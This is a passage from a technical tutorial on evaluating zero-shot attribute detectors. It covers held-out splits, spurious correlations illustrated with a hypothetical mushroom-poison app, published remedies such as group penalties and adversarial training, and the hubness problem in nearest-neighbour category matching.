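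A category can also be familiar to one part of a system and new to another. Many vision-language models join a trained image encoder to a trained language model and then train the combination on pairs of images and text. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the combined model fails to recognise a concept missing from these pairs, even if both parts had already learned it. For such a system, "unseen" is therefore too vague unless the tester also names the stage of training that left the category out.

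One possible remedy is to remove the test categories from a trained model. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, did this by shrinking the parameters that mattered more for those categories than for others. They then tested 13 methods that teach CLIP a category from a few labelled images. Performance fell by 55% on average, and CoOp, a popular method, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. As a check, they trained CLIP models from scratch without certain categories and saw a similar trend.

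Removal may go too far, though. Before receiving any examples, the altered model averaged 0.035% accuracy, which is worse than guessing among a few hundred names. A model that had never seen the categories should do about as well as guessing, so the procedure seems to have pushed the model away from the right answers as well as erasing what it had learned about the categories.

### Matching the split to the purpose

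The best split copies the gap between what the system trained on and what it will meet in use. For the mushroom app, the options look like this:

| What users will photograph | What to hold out | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Species from the training set | Some photographs of each species | The detector works on new pictures of familiar species |
| New species with close relatives in training | Species at random | The attribute carries over to close relatives |
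| Species from new genera | Whole genera | The attribute carries over without close relatives |
| Species unknown to science when the encoder was trained | Species described since then, with their whole genera | The attribute carries over to things new to the entire system |

The webcap belongs in the third row because no other member of its genus is in the app's training set. A random split of species would make the app's makers too optimistic. A split by genus is fair even if the encoder's training data included webcaps, provided that the app will use the same encoder and its users will mostly photograph species that are well documented on the web. Pretraining then helps in use just as it helped in the test. The last row matters for dangers that don't exist yet, such as a new kind of scam, because nobody has written captions about them.

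*Invariant Atoms* (2026), a study of language models' internal numbers, is a good example of how to state the limits of a held-out test. It sorts texts into 1,400 groups, each containing one text and its altered versions, and holds out 284 whole groups. Related topics can still occur in both the held-out and remaining groups, so the study claims transfer to new groups of texts but not to new topics.

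Whichever categories the makers hold out for testing, they need a separate set for tuning. *Zero-Shot Learning* divides the fifty animals into 27 for training, 13 for choosing settings and 10 for the final test, because animals used to choose the settings would no longer be a fair test of how the system handles new ones. Holding out each genus in turn and publishing every result also helps, since a single genus may happen to be easy and an average can hide a poor result.

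Comparisons between near and distant categories should keep everything else as equal as possible. *Zero-Shot Learning* tested methods on ImageNet categories within two steps of the training categories in a tree of concepts, and on those within three. The best method's accuracy was 9.26% within two steps and 2.29% within three. But the number of possible names also rose from 1,509 to 7,678, which made a lucky guess about a fifth as likely, so the figures don't show how much of the drop was due to distance.

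Some attributes can't be tested this way. If every poisonous species known to the makers belonged to one genus, holding out that genus would leave the detector with no positive examples to learn from, and keeping it in training would leave none for the test. Fircă and colleagues dropped 66 attributes that they couldn't split properly, some of which occurred in only one supercategory. Their averages therefore cover only attributes that were spread widely enough to test.

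## Checking whether the detector learned the attribute itself

A score on held-out categories can show that a detector fails on new kinds of things, but it can't show the cause, which determines how to fix it. The detector may have learned a different attribute that usually accompanies the intended one, such as brown instead of furry if nearly all the furry animals in the training photographs are brown. Or it may have learned the attribute only as it looks in familiar categories, and a fluffy towel doesn't look much like a fluffy dog. Researchers have proposed remedies for both faults that require different amounts of prior knowledge about the new category.

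### When a different property stands in for the attribute

Suppose the makers of the mushroom app have 1,000 training photographs, half of them of poisonous species. In 95% of the photographs, the mushroom is either both poisonous and brightly coloured or neither. Among the new species that users will photograph, this is true in only 50% of cases. A detector that uses only colour is right 95% of the time in training but 50% on new species, which is no better than chance.

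A detector can ignore the clue that works best on new species if another clue is more accurate in the training data. Suppose the gills show a real sign of the toxin, which is right 90% of the time on familiar and new species alike, and that the two clues err independently. In the training data, a bright mushroom is 19 times as likely to be poisonous as edible (95 to 5), and one with the gill sign is 9 times as likely (90 to 10). The best possible rule for the training data therefore follows colour whenever the clues disagree, so it always gives the same answer as colour alone. On new species, that rule is right half the time, while the gill sign alone would be right 90% of the time.

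AUC only weakly indicates this problem. The gills still affect the detector's scores, so it ranks a mushroom with both signs above one with colour alone, and its AUC on the new species is 0.70. That is close to the average of 0.727 for Lampert and colleagues' detectors on unseen animals, even though this detector's yes-or-no answers are worthless.

Fifty of the 1,000 training photographs show a dull poisonous mushroom or a bright edible one. A detector that relies on colour gets all 50 wrong, whereas one that relies on the gills gets about 45 right. The makers should therefore score these photographs separately to find out which feature the detector uses.

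They should also count the species. If the photographs cover twenty species with 50 pictures each, all the exceptions might be death caps, which are a dull olive. A flexible detector can memorise the death cap as a special case, score 100% in training and go on using colour for everything else. To catch this, the makers have to train without the death cap and then test on it. (A whole kind of thing can also be the stand-in, as when a probe for "tastes good" in effect detects food, and detectors of lies can pick up stand-ins too.)

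### Rewarding related attributes for sharing features

In 2014, Dinesh Jayaraman, Fei Sha and Kristen Grauman published a remedy that uses information about which attributes are related in meaning. "Red belly" and "yellow belly" both describe the belly, so their detectors should use the same part of the image. Detectors for "brown" and "furry" should use different features, because one is a colour and the other a texture, even if the two always occur together in training. *Divide, Share, and Conquer*, a later chapter by Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues, describes the method.

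The method trains linear detectors for all the attributes at once. Each detector gives a weight to every image feature, and training looks for the weights *W* that minimise

*L(W)* + *λ* Σ_d Σ_l ‖*w*_d^(S_l)‖₂

*L(W)* measures the detectors' errors on the training photographs. *S_l* is a group of related attributes, and *w*_d^(S_l) lists the weights that this group's detectors give to feature *d*. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squares of those weights. The number *λ* sets how much the penalty counts.

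Suppose "furry" and "silky" are both in the texture group, and each needs one feature with a weight of 1. If they use the same feature, the penalty is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. If they use different features, it is 1 + 1 = 2. A feature that measures brownness may help predict "furry", because the two are correlated, but it doesn't help predict "silky". Using it for "furry" therefore doesn't get the lower penalty for sharing, so training tends to favor a feature that measures texture.

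The separation between unrelated attributes comes entirely from the formula's discount for sharing features within a group. "Furry" and "brown" belong to different groups, so their combined penalty is 2 whether or not they use the same feature. If no attribute is in two groups, both parts of the formula are sums over groups, so you could train each group on its own, with the same *λ*, and get the same detectors. Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues describe the method as making unrelated attributes compete for features, which isn't quite what the formula does.

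An attribute such as "poisonous" may have no closely related attributes in the table, which would leave it in a group of one. The penalty is then the absolute size of each weight, a standard method known as the lasso. On all three datasets in the chapter, the lasso did slightly worse on unseen categories than ordinary detectors.

### Three test sets

The three datasets were the animal photographs, a collection of 200 bird species with 312 attributes, and the everyday objects from Farhadi and colleagues with 25 of their attributes. The researchers trained on 60% of the photographs of seen categories and then scored the detectors on three sets of images:

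- Unseen: photographs of categories that were not in training.
- All-seen: the remaining photographs of familiar categories.
- Hard-seen: those among the remaining photographs that contradict the usual entry for their category, such as an albino elephant for "grey" or a cat with hidden ears for "ear".

The animals have no hard-seen set, because all photographs of a species share the same labels. The figures below are average precision on a 100-point scale. They are best compared within a column, since average precision depends on how common the attributes are in each test set.

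| Dataset and detector | Unseen | Hard-seen | All-seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, standard | 53.7 | – | 66.9 |
| Animals, group penalty | 55.0 | – | 64.8 |
| Birds, standard | 18.4 | 27.1 | 23.7 |
| Birds, group penalty | 21.1 | 29.6 | 26.5 |
| Objects, standard | 27.3 | 28.5 | 37.7 |
| Objects, group penalty | 29.9 | 33.2 | 30.2 |

On the animals and the objects, the group penalty made the detectors worse on familiar categories and better on new ones. In the mushroom example, a detector that switched from colour to gills would lose 5 points on familiar species, because colour is informative about them, and gain 40 on new ones. When the image was blurred or the object very small, the penalised detectors also tended to fail where the standard ones succeeded, since guessing from context helps in those cases.

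On the bird data, by contrast, the penalty helped on all three test sets. Giving up a correlation can't by itself explain a gain on familiar birds. A likelier reason is that selecting features jointly for related attributes, such as the many belly colours, pools their examples.

The gains are small. On the animals, the gap between seen and unseen categories shrank from 13.2 points to 9.8, but 2.1 of those 3.4 points came from doing worse on the seen animals. A developer who reports only that the gap narrowed could therefore be describing mostly a decline on seen categories. Naming accuracy didn't always improve with the attribute scores. It rose from 26.3% to 30.6% on the unseen animals but fell from 20.1% to 19.4% on the unseen objects, even though their attribute scores had improved.

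The same comparison included Farhadi and colleagues' remedy, which selects features within one category at a time. On unseen categories it raised average precision by only 0.7 points for the birds and 0.02 for the objects, so it may improve detection of the attributes themselves less than its earlier gain in naming suggested. It can't help when two attributes also vary together within a category, as they would if only the metal cars in the photographs had visible wheels.

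### Using the correlations of the new categories

Some correlations hold in new categories too, and a detector that ignores them loses useful information. Chemmengath, Paul and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Target Shift in Zero-shot Learning using Grouped Adversarial Learning*, therefore use the class-attribute table to find out which correlations will change. For two attributes, let *ρ_s* be their correlation among the seen categories and *ρ_u* their correlation among the unseen ones. The size of the change is

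Δ = max{ sgn(*ρ_s*) · (*ρ_s* − *ρ_u*), 0 }

where sgn is +1 or −1 depending on the sign. If each attribute is present half the time, 95% agreement is a correlation of 0.9 and 50% agreement is a correlation of 0. For "poisonous" and "brightly coloured", Δ is therefore 0.9. If the correlation were even stronger among the new species, Δ would be 0 and the method would leave the pair alone.

The method then trains a second classifier as an opponent. An encoder *h* turns a photograph *x* into features, a predictor *f₁* estimates "poisonous" from them, and the opponent *f₂* estimates "brightly coloured" from the same features. Training solves

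min over *f₁*, *h*, and max over *f₂*, of Σ [ error of *f₁(h(x))* − *λ*Δ · error of *f₂(h(x))* ]

This sum is smaller when *f₁* does well and *f₂* does badly, so training the encoder to reduce it removes information about colour from the features. When there are many attributes, Chemmengath and colleagues sort them into groups and set up opponents only between groups, to keep the computation manageable.

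The first experiment used artificial data, so that the correlation between a main label and a side label could be set directly. Each item had ten numbers, five that depended on the main label and five on the side label. The two labels agreed in 80% of training items, a correlation of 0.6. An ordinary classifier's accuracy on the main label fell steadily as the test correlation fell from 1 to −1. With an opponent and *λ* = 1, accuracy varied much less, and this setting worked best on test data with no correlation.

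A larger *λ* was best when the test correlation was near −0.5, because the classifier had begun to give negative weights to the side label's features and so had learned the opposite of the correlation in its training data. A mushroom app with too strong an opponent could treat bright colours as a sign of safety.

On real images, Chemmengath and colleagues report only how well the systems name unseen categories. They added opponents to four existing methods on four datasets, and accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 7.6 points. With label embedding, accuracy on the unseen animals rose from 52.9% to 58.2%. Part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline, since the published figure for label embedding on those animals is 62.5%.

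The result on a new split is more persuasive. Chemmengath and colleagues chose the unseen animals so that the correlations would change as much as possible, which cut label embedding's accuracy from 52.9% to 25.3%. Training with the opponents raised it to 42.5%.

However, to calculate *ρ_u* for "poisonous" and "brightly coloured", the app's makers need to know which of the new species are poisonous, which is what the app is meant to find out. An expert's overall judgement might do instead. If mycologists say colour is no guide to poison among the species outside the training set, the makers can set *ρ_u* to 0 without knowing whether any particular species is poisonous.

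### Inventing categories and checking locations

*Using Fictitious Class Representations to Boost Discriminative Zero-Shot Learners* (Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a system that needs no information about the new categories during training. The system summarises each image as a separate list of numbers for each attribute. For some training images, it deletes the lists for a random selection of attributes, along with the same entries in the category's row, and treats the result as an example of an invented category. A zebra might become an animal with a zebra's row except for "striped". As a result, attributes that always occur together in the real categories sometimes occur separately in training.

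In a toy example of the effect, two seen categories lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unseen one lies at (−1, 1). The sum of the coordinates is enough to separate the seen categories, so ordinary training produced a boundary based on the sum. The unseen category's sum is 0, which puts it on the boundary. Setting one or both of the seen categories' coordinates to 0 gives five invented categories, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 0). To tell these apart, the model has to use each coordinate separately.

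The invented categories raised naming accuracy on held-out categories from 60.5% to 64.1% for birds, from 61.5% to 65.5% for animals and from 57.1% to 58.6% for scenes. For animals and scenes, these gains recovered only part of the accuracy lost by switching to a different image encoder. The original system had scored 68.9% on animals and 60.3% on scenes.

The method also assumes that each attribute's list contains information about that attribute and little else. If the list for "poisonous" mostly records colour, deleting both the list and the "poisonous" entry teaches the model that mushrooms without the bright colour are safe. This makes the original fault worse.

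Another way to separate attributes is to tie each one to a place in the image. Xu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, give the example of a yellow warbler, which has a yellow crown and a yellow belly. A model that learns to expect the two together may fail on Scott's oriole, which has a yellow belly but a black crown. Their system learns one vector for each attribute, compares it with the image features at every location and uses the best match as the attribute's score. They add the group penalty from 2014, with "yellow belly" and "yellow crown" in different groups. Anyone can then check whether the best match for "yellow belly" is actually on the belly.

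Adding the penalty raised the share of body parts that the system located correctly from 35.2% to 49.0%. Accuracy rose from 38.8% to 60.2% for heads, but only from 25.2% to 25.9% for backs. Accuracy at naming unseen birds rose by only 0.3 points, to 71.8%. A team that measured only naming accuracy might have dropped the penalty as useless, even though it made the system use the right part of the bird much more often.

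*Attribute Prototype Network for Any-Shot Learning* (Xu, Xian and colleagues, 2022), an extended version, also shows remaining failures. The system still sometimes confuses a yellow belly with a yellow breast, and in one picture of a rat it marks the bars of the cage as stripes. "Poisonous" has no location on a mushroom, so there is no right answer to compare a map of the best matches with. But if the map kept highlighting the grass around the mushroom, the makers would know something was wrong.

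### When the attribute looks different in the new category

These remedies all assume that the training images contain a better clue, which may not be true if the attribute takes a new form. *Transductive Multi-view Zero-Shot Learning* (Fu, Hospedales and colleagues, 2015) points out that zebras and pigs both have tails, but they look very different. A detector trained on zebras and other familiar animals may learn to recognize their tails correctly and still miss a pig's.

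Fu and colleagues call the general problem projection domain shift. The projection is the function that turns an image into attribute scores, and the domain is the set of categories it applies to. The best projection for the seen categories isn't the best one for the unseen categories, so the scores for new items are systematically off. When Fu and colleagues plotted animal photographs by their 85 attribute scores, the photographs of zebras, a seen category, lay around the point given by the zebra's row in the table, but those of pigs, an unseen category, lay far from the pig's point.

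The hard-seen set helps to distinguish a change in the attribute's appearance from reliance on a correlated stand-in. A detector that relies on a stand-in fails on familiar exceptions as well as on new categories. If a detector handles the familiar exceptions well and fails only on the new categories, a change in appearance is the more likely cause. Sonthalia and colleagues found that the direction from clean to dirty often differs between kitchens and carpets, which suggests that current image encoders still have this problem.

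### Using unlabelled items from the new category

Unlabelled photographs of the new category can reveal a shift in a detector's scores. Suppose the app's detector for "ring on stem" scores about 0.8 on familiar species with a ring and 0.2 on those without, and the threshold is 0.5. In a new genus the rings are thin, and the corresponding scores are 0.4 and 0.1. The detector still scores every mushroom with a ring above every one without, but it misses every ring because 0.4 is below the threshold. A few hundred unlabelled photographs would show two clusters of scores, and the makers could move the threshold to 0.25.

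Fu and colleagues' remedy is more elaborate, but it also depends on the pattern in unlabelled items. They describe each unlabelled image in three ways: by its visual features, by its attribute scores, and by a predicted word vector, a list of numbers representing how a category's name is used in text. They then project all three into a common space where the descriptions of the same image lie close together. If *Φᵢ* holds the images in description *i* and *Wᵢ* is its projection, the method minimises the sum of ‖*ΦᵢWᵢ* − *ΦⱼWⱼ*‖² over all pairs of descriptions. This reduces the influence of errors that appear in only one description. To get new attribute scores, they map the visual features into the common space and from there back to the attributes.

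The best evidence for this comes from videos of social events, such as birthday parties and weddings. People had labelled each video separately for 69 attributes. Fu and colleagues trained on four kinds of event and tested on another four, and raised mean average precision for the attributes from 0.267 to 0.355. This directly measures attribute accuracy on new categories. The improvement is large, but it rests on only four new categories and the final score is still low.

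The gains in naming the unseen animals were larger. Accuracy rose from DAP's 38.4% to 49.0% with hand-designed image features, and from DAP's 51.0% to 73.5% with features from a neural network. But the full system also uses word vectors and passes names from one image to similar ones, so the correction for shift accounts for only part of the gains.

Unlabelled items are less useful when every item in the category has the same value. Every deadly webcap is poisonous, so the scores of a thousand webcaps would form one cluster. If that cluster is on the wrong side of the threshold, nothing in the photographs reveals the error. The three descriptions in Fu and colleagues' method can't reveal it either, because the attribute scores and the word vectors both come from models trained on the familiar categories.

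### Fitting a detector to one category

If an attribute looks different from one category to the next, a separate detector for each category is a natural idea, but it is hard to build one for a category that has no labelled examples.

Niu, Cai and Veeraraghavan (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning via Category-Specific Visual-Semantic Mapping*, use the new category's row of attributes. They start from a form of label embedding, which uses a single matrix *W* for all categories. For each new category *c* they fit a separate matrix *W^c* by minimising

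‖(*Xᵀ W^c A* − *Y*) *S^c*‖²

together with some terms that keep the weights small and the matrices for different categories similar. *X* holds the training images, *A* the rows of the seen categories and *Y* the correct answers. *S^c* contains the similarity between the row of the new category and the row of each seen one, so errors on similar categories count more. For a new kind of dog, the fit would pay more attention to wolves than to whales.

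Accuracy in naming unseen categories rose from 49.7% to 59.7% on birds, from 82.5% to 88.0% on scenes and from 40.3% to 44.6% on dog breeds. The scene test had only 200 images, so its gain is 11 images. When Niu and colleagues also used unlabelled images of the new categories, accuracy reached 64.4%, 92.5% and 50.6%. They don't report scores for the attributes, but they show two photographs of flea markets that the shared matrix had labelled as shoe shops. The separate matrix gave both photographs higher values for "cloth" and "cluttered space".

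This wouldn't be enough for the webcap, which has gills but no ring and no cup. Its similarity score, by the paper's measure, is 0.71 with the field mushroom, 0.58 with each of the two deadly species, and 0 with the chanterelle and the penny bun. Among the three species with nonzero scores, having a cup still perfectly separates the poisonous ones from the edible one. The new detector would therefore rely on the cup and classify the webcap as safe because it has none.

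Chao-Yeh Chen and Grauman took a different approach, which Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues also describe. To build a detector for "furry" on dogs, they train on images of every category but make errors on dogs count more. This requires images of dogs with and without the attribute, and most combinations of category and attribute have too few. They fill the gaps by looking for patterns in the detectors they do have. Each category, attribute and image feature gets a short list of numbers (*O*, *A* and *C*), and the weight of feature *d* in the detector for attribute *m* on category *t* is approximately

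Σ_k *O*_tk *A*_mk *C*_dk

Detectors for spotted dogs and brown dogs help determine the list for "dog", and a detector for striped zebras helps determine the list for "striped". Multiplying the lists gives a detector for striped dogs without using any pictures of them.

They tested it on 384 kinds of object with 25 attributes by removing one detector at a time and inferring it from the rest. Mean average precision was 0.714 for one detector shared by all categories, 0.730 for detectors fitted with labelled images of the category, and 0.726 for inferred detectors. On 280 kinds of scene, the figures were 0.634, 0.651 and 0.643. The inferred detectors helped most where an attribute had an unusual form, such as the spots on a killer whale. They did worse than the shared detector on attributes that look much the same everywhere, such as "black".

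Borrowing the detector of the most closely related category scored only 0.619 on the objects, well below the shared detector, which was trained on many categories. Borrowing in this way would mean, for example, using a detector for furry wolves when there is none for furry dogs.

However, these categories weren't unseen in the usual sense. The system lacked a detector for one attribute of a category, but it could have detectors for the category's other attributes, trained on labelled images. The method also needs some categories in which the attribute varies, so it suits "deceptive" better than "poisonous", as does Farhadi and colleagues' remedy.

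### What each remedy needs to know

| Remedy | Information about the new category | Scores that improved | Use for "poisonous" on a webcap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group penalty | None | Attributes, some naming | Little, unless the table has related attributes |
| Opponents weighted by change in correlation | Its row, or an estimate of the new correlations | Naming | Possible with an expert's estimate |
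| Invented categories | None | Naming | Risky if the model already confuses colour with poison |
| Attribute vectors with locations | None | Location of body parts, naming | A rough check on what the detector is using |
| Common space for several descriptions | Many unlabelled images | Attributes, naming | Poor, because all webcaps have the same value |
| Refitting on similar categories | Its row of visible attributes | Naming | Fails in the example above |
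| Inferred category-specific detectors | Labelled images for other attributes | Attributes | None, because no species varies |

"None" applies only to the particular category that the detector will meet. The strength of the group penalty was chosen using held-out images of unseen categories, and Dabbah and El-Yaniv also chose their settings on held-out categories. Without such a set, a developer has no good way to choose the strength, because using no penalty will often give the best results on the familiar data.

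If the makers already know about a correlation, better training data may be the simplest remedy. In the mushroom example, colour predicts poison better than the gills do only because it matches poison in more than 90% of the training photographs. If the makers add 56 more exceptions, half dull and poisonous and half bright and edible, that share falls just below 90%. The best rule for the training data then uses the gills, and accuracy on new species rises from 50% to 90%. A real detector wouldn't switch so cleanly, and the extra photographs would have to come from several species so that it couldn't simply memorise them.

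## Checking for hubness when items are matched to categories

The remedies so far mostly repair an attribute detector. But the mushroom app might instead match each photograph to a species and copy the "poisonous" entry from that species' row in the table. Even if the table is correct, the matching can fail because the app may match a large share of all photographs to one species, whatever they show. Researchers call such a species a hub, and the tendency to produce hubs is called hubness.

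Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2017) describe the usual way of matching in *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition*. Each category has a prototype, a single point that stands for it, such as its row of attributes or the word vector of its name. A mapping learned from the seen categories turns each photograph into a point in the same space, and the system chooses the most similar prototype, often the nearest one.

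### Ten photographs and four species

Suppose the prototypes of four new species lie on a line at −6, −1, 4 and 8, and the app has ten photographs of these species. A good mapping would put each photograph close to its own species' prototype, but many mappings pull every point towards the centre. Suppose this one multiplies each position by 0.4.

| Species | Prototype | Photographs without the pull | Photographs with the pull | Matches with the pull |
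|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −7, −6, −5 | −2.8, −2.4, −2.0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2, −1, 0 | −0.8, −0.4, 0 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3, 5 | 1.2, 2.0 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 7, 9 | 2.8, 3.6 | 0 |

Without the pull, all ten photographs are matched correctly. With it, only four are, and seven are matched to species B: its own three, all three of A's and one of C's.

To measure this, a tester counts how many items have each prototype among their *k* nearest. This count is the prototype's k-occurrence, *N_k*. In the table *k* is 1 and the counts are 0, 7, 3 and 0. The usual summary is the skewness of the counts,

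*S* = (1/*ℓ*) Σᵢ (*N_k(i)* − *μ*)³ / *σ*³

where *ℓ* is the number of prototypes and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Cubing gives a single very large count more weight than several slightly small ones. Here the mean is 2.5, the average cubed deviation is 15 and *σ*³ is 23.7, so the skewness is 0.63. The correct counts (3, 3, 2 and 2) have a skewness of 0.

Skewness can mislead when there are few categories. Counts of 4, 2, 2 and 2 hardly show a hub, yet their skewness is 1.15, the highest value possible with four prototypes. The maximum for *ℓ* prototypes is (*ℓ* − 2)/√(*ℓ* − 1), which grows with *ℓ*, so scores from tests with different numbers of prototypes aren't comparable. It's safer to look at the counts themselves. *GICDM* (2026) also measures the share of antihubs, which are points that aren't near neighbours of any other point. In the example, half the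 species are antihubs.

### Why high dimension produces hubs

Hubs also appear without any mapping. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. The average count is always five. The skewness of the counts was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.06 in twenty and 19.21 in a hundred, where some points had counts in the hundreds. In 50 real datasets, skewness also tended to rise with the number of dimensions.

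The squared distance between an item *x* and a prototype *y* shows where the unevenness comes from:

‖*x* − *y*‖² = ‖*x*‖² + ‖*y*‖² − 2*x·y*

For a given photograph, ‖*x*‖² is the same for every prototype, so the app's choice depends on −2*x·y*, which varies with the photograph, and ‖*y*‖². The ‖*y*‖² term is the same for every photograph and gives prototypes near the origin a fixed advantage. If the items are centred on the origin, −2*x·y* averages to zero over all of them, so prototypes near the origin are closer to the items on average.

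This advantage hardly matters in three dimensions, because each of 10,000 points has neighbours close to it in every coordinate. In a hundred dimensions no point has such close neighbours, and the distances to most points are nearly equal, so a small fixed advantage can decide many matches.

Scaling every vector to the same length might remove the advantage. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that this lowered the skewness of one random dataset from 11.62 to 0.37. However, it works fully only if the items are centred on the origin. Otherwise, prototypes that point in the same direction as the average item still have an advantage.

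### Hubs after a regression mapping

Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving Zero-Shot Learning by Mitigating the Hubness Problem*, found that mapping items into the space of categories makes hubness much worse. Their main test was translation, with each Italian word acting as a category. They represented words as lists of 300 numbers, used 5,000 word pairs to learn a linear mapping from English to Italian, and applied it to 1,500 new English words. The system then searched 200,000 Italian words for the one nearest to each mapped word.

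When the test words' true Italian vectors were used, no Italian word was among the 20 nearest neighbours of more than 11 test words. With the mapped vectors, the highest counts were 40 and 57 in two versions of the mapping. Many hubs were junk from the web. For example, the system translated "backwardness", "progressivism" and "orthodoxies" as "11/09/2002".

Their correction ranks all the English words by their similarity to each Italian word. To translate "backwardness", the system then chooses the Italian word for which "backwardness" ranks highest, rather than the Italian word nearest to it. A hub is similar to many English words, so most of them come far down its list. The correction raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.7%, and the system translated "backwardness" correctly as "arretratezza".

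The same correction also raised accuracy on images, from 1.0% to 1.5% when the system had to choose among 5,000 words to label a picture. It removed the worst hubs, cutting the largest count from 190 to 20, but nearly all the labels were still wrong.

The correction needs many items at once, because a single photograph would come first in every species' list. The app's makers could use a stored collection of unlabelled photographs, but the results would depend on the mix of species in it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 photographs show species A. A typical photograph of A is then about 450th in A's own list, and the app will assign it to species B if it is 100th in B's. The method can therefore remove correct matches from a species that really is common.

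### Mapping categories into the space of items

Dinu and colleagues left open why the mapping creates hubs. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, traced it to the pull towards the centre. The usual mapping comes from ridge regression, which chooses the matrix *M* that minimises

‖*MA* − *B*‖² + *λ*‖*M*‖²

Here *A* holds the training items and *B* the prototypes of their categories. The second term penalises large weights, which favours small predictions. This pull remains when *λ* is 0, because when an item only partly determines its prototype, the prediction with the smallest squared error lies closer to the average. Shigeto and colleagues prove that the mapped training items never spread more widely along their main direction than the prototypes do, and they expect the same tendency for new items.

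The distance formula shows what this does to the match. If the mapping multiplies every *x* by 0.4, the term 2*x·y* shrinks to 40% of its size and ‖*y*‖² doesn't change. The fixed advantage of central prototypes then counts 2.5 times as much, relative to the information from the photograph. (This differs from the projection domain shift of the previous section, which can move a category's items in any direction.)

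Shigeto and colleagues therefore map the prototypes into the space of the items, which shrinks *y*. If the factor is again 0.4, 2*x·y* falls to 40% but ‖*y*‖² falls to 16%, so the fixed advantage counts only 0.4 times as much relative to 2*x·y*. In the example with ten photographs, this raises the number of correct matches from four to seven, and no species gets more than four photographs. The problem isn't fully solved, because species C now gets none.

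Their proof compares the two directions for normally distributed data. Real data aren't normally distributed, so the experiments are better evidence. One experiment used the standard animal photographs, with prototypes made from the animals' names, and others translated words into English. Zhang, Xiang and Gong (2016), in *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning*, later compared the two directions using attributes as prototypes and a neural network instead of ridge regression.

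| Test | Accuracy, items mapped | Accuracy, categories mapped | Skewness, items mapped | Skewness, categories mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen animals from names (Shigeto and colleagues) | 22.6% | 41.3% | 2.61 | 0.08 |
| French words into English (Shigeto and colleagues) | 0.3% | 36.6% | 67.79 | 2.56 |
| Unseen animals from attributes (Zhang and colleagues) | 60.6% | 86.7% | 0.42 | −0.48 |

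The first row shows a clear case of hubness. With ten unseen animals, the skewness can't exceed 2.67, so a value of 2.61 means that almost all of the skew came from one animal's high count. But low skewness doesn't guarantee good matches. Shigeto and colleagues also tried canonical correlation analysis, which maps items and prototypes into a common space, on the same animals. Its skewness was 2.00, lower than ridge regression's, but its accuracy was 9.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

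The last row is harder to explain by hubness alone. A skewness of 0.42 is small for ten animals, yet reversing the mapping raised accuracy by 26 points. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the photographs, the ten animals formed compact groups in the space of image features but overlapped in the space of attributes. Part of the gain probably comes from those compact groups. The encoder had trained on ImageNet, so the leak of "unseen" animals described earlier may have made the groups more compact than they would be for new animals.

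On 50 unseen bird species, reversing a plain linear regression raised accuracy from 40.7% to 45.7%. With the neural network, reversal lowered skewness from 8.27 to 2.26. (The first figure is above 6.86, the limit for 50 prototypes, so it must cover a larger set.)

Reversing the mapping has a drawback for someone who wants to know whether an animal is dangerous. A mapping from photographs to attributes produces a score for "fierce" before it names the animal, so a user can read that score even for an animal nobody has described. The reversed mapping turns rows of attributes into image features and produces no such score, so the user can only copy the value for "fierce" from the matched animal.

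### Objects scanned in three dimensions

Hubness is worse when the features separate the categories poorly. Cheraghian, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating the Hubness Problem for Zero-Shot Learning of 3D Objects*, studied point clouds, which record an object's shape as a set of points in space. Their encoder had only 30 categories of 3D model to learn from, whereas image encoders learn from millions of labelled pictures. The point-cloud features for different kinds of object overlapped heavily.

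Cheraghian and colleagues already mapped categories into the space of items, and they added a penalty to the training. After each batch of 64 objects, the system counts how often it predicted each seen category and adds the skewness of those counts to the error.

With the penalty, accuracy on ten unseen kinds of object rose from 30.6% to 33.9%, or about 30 more correct out of 908 test objects. On two other collections it rose from 10.7% to 12.5% and from 4.1% to 6.2%, but these gains were only two and four objects. On bird photographs the system scored 59.4%, compared with 58.3% for Zhang and colleagues. The penalty may help a little, but it doesn't make up for poor features.

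### Hubs in current models

Image-text models like CLIP match a photograph to a category by comparing the photograph's embedding with the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a death cap". These models have hubs even though they scale all vectors to the same length.

In *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often CLIP placed each image among the 15 best matches for a written query. A few images appeared in very many of these lists, while many appeared in almost none. The most frequent images were mostly wrong matches, and the correct ones tended to appear less often. *TowerBridge* (2026) examined 21 CLIP models on a similar task. For the median model, 28.1% of the wrong images ranked first were hubs, and a correction reduced this share to 18.7%.

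Those tests search for images. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), Sato, Kiyama and colleagues studied the choice among categories, which is closer to the app's task. CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in two separate regions, and a common correction moves them together. If *g* is the difference between the average image and the average text, the correction subtracts *αg* from every image and adds *αg* to every category's text *t_c*. Before rescaling, this changes the score of category *c* by

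−*α* *g·t_c*

plus terms that are the same for all categories. Some categories therefore get a bonus on every photograph, whatever it shows.

A small correction often helped, but a large one (*α* = 0.5) lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on average over ten datasets, and by 10.5 points in a larger CLIP model. At the worst setting, 33,804 correct answers became wrong, and on average 67% of these new errors went to five categories per dataset. Subtracting the bonus recovered part of the lost accuracy in most cases, which is good evidence that the bonus was a cause.

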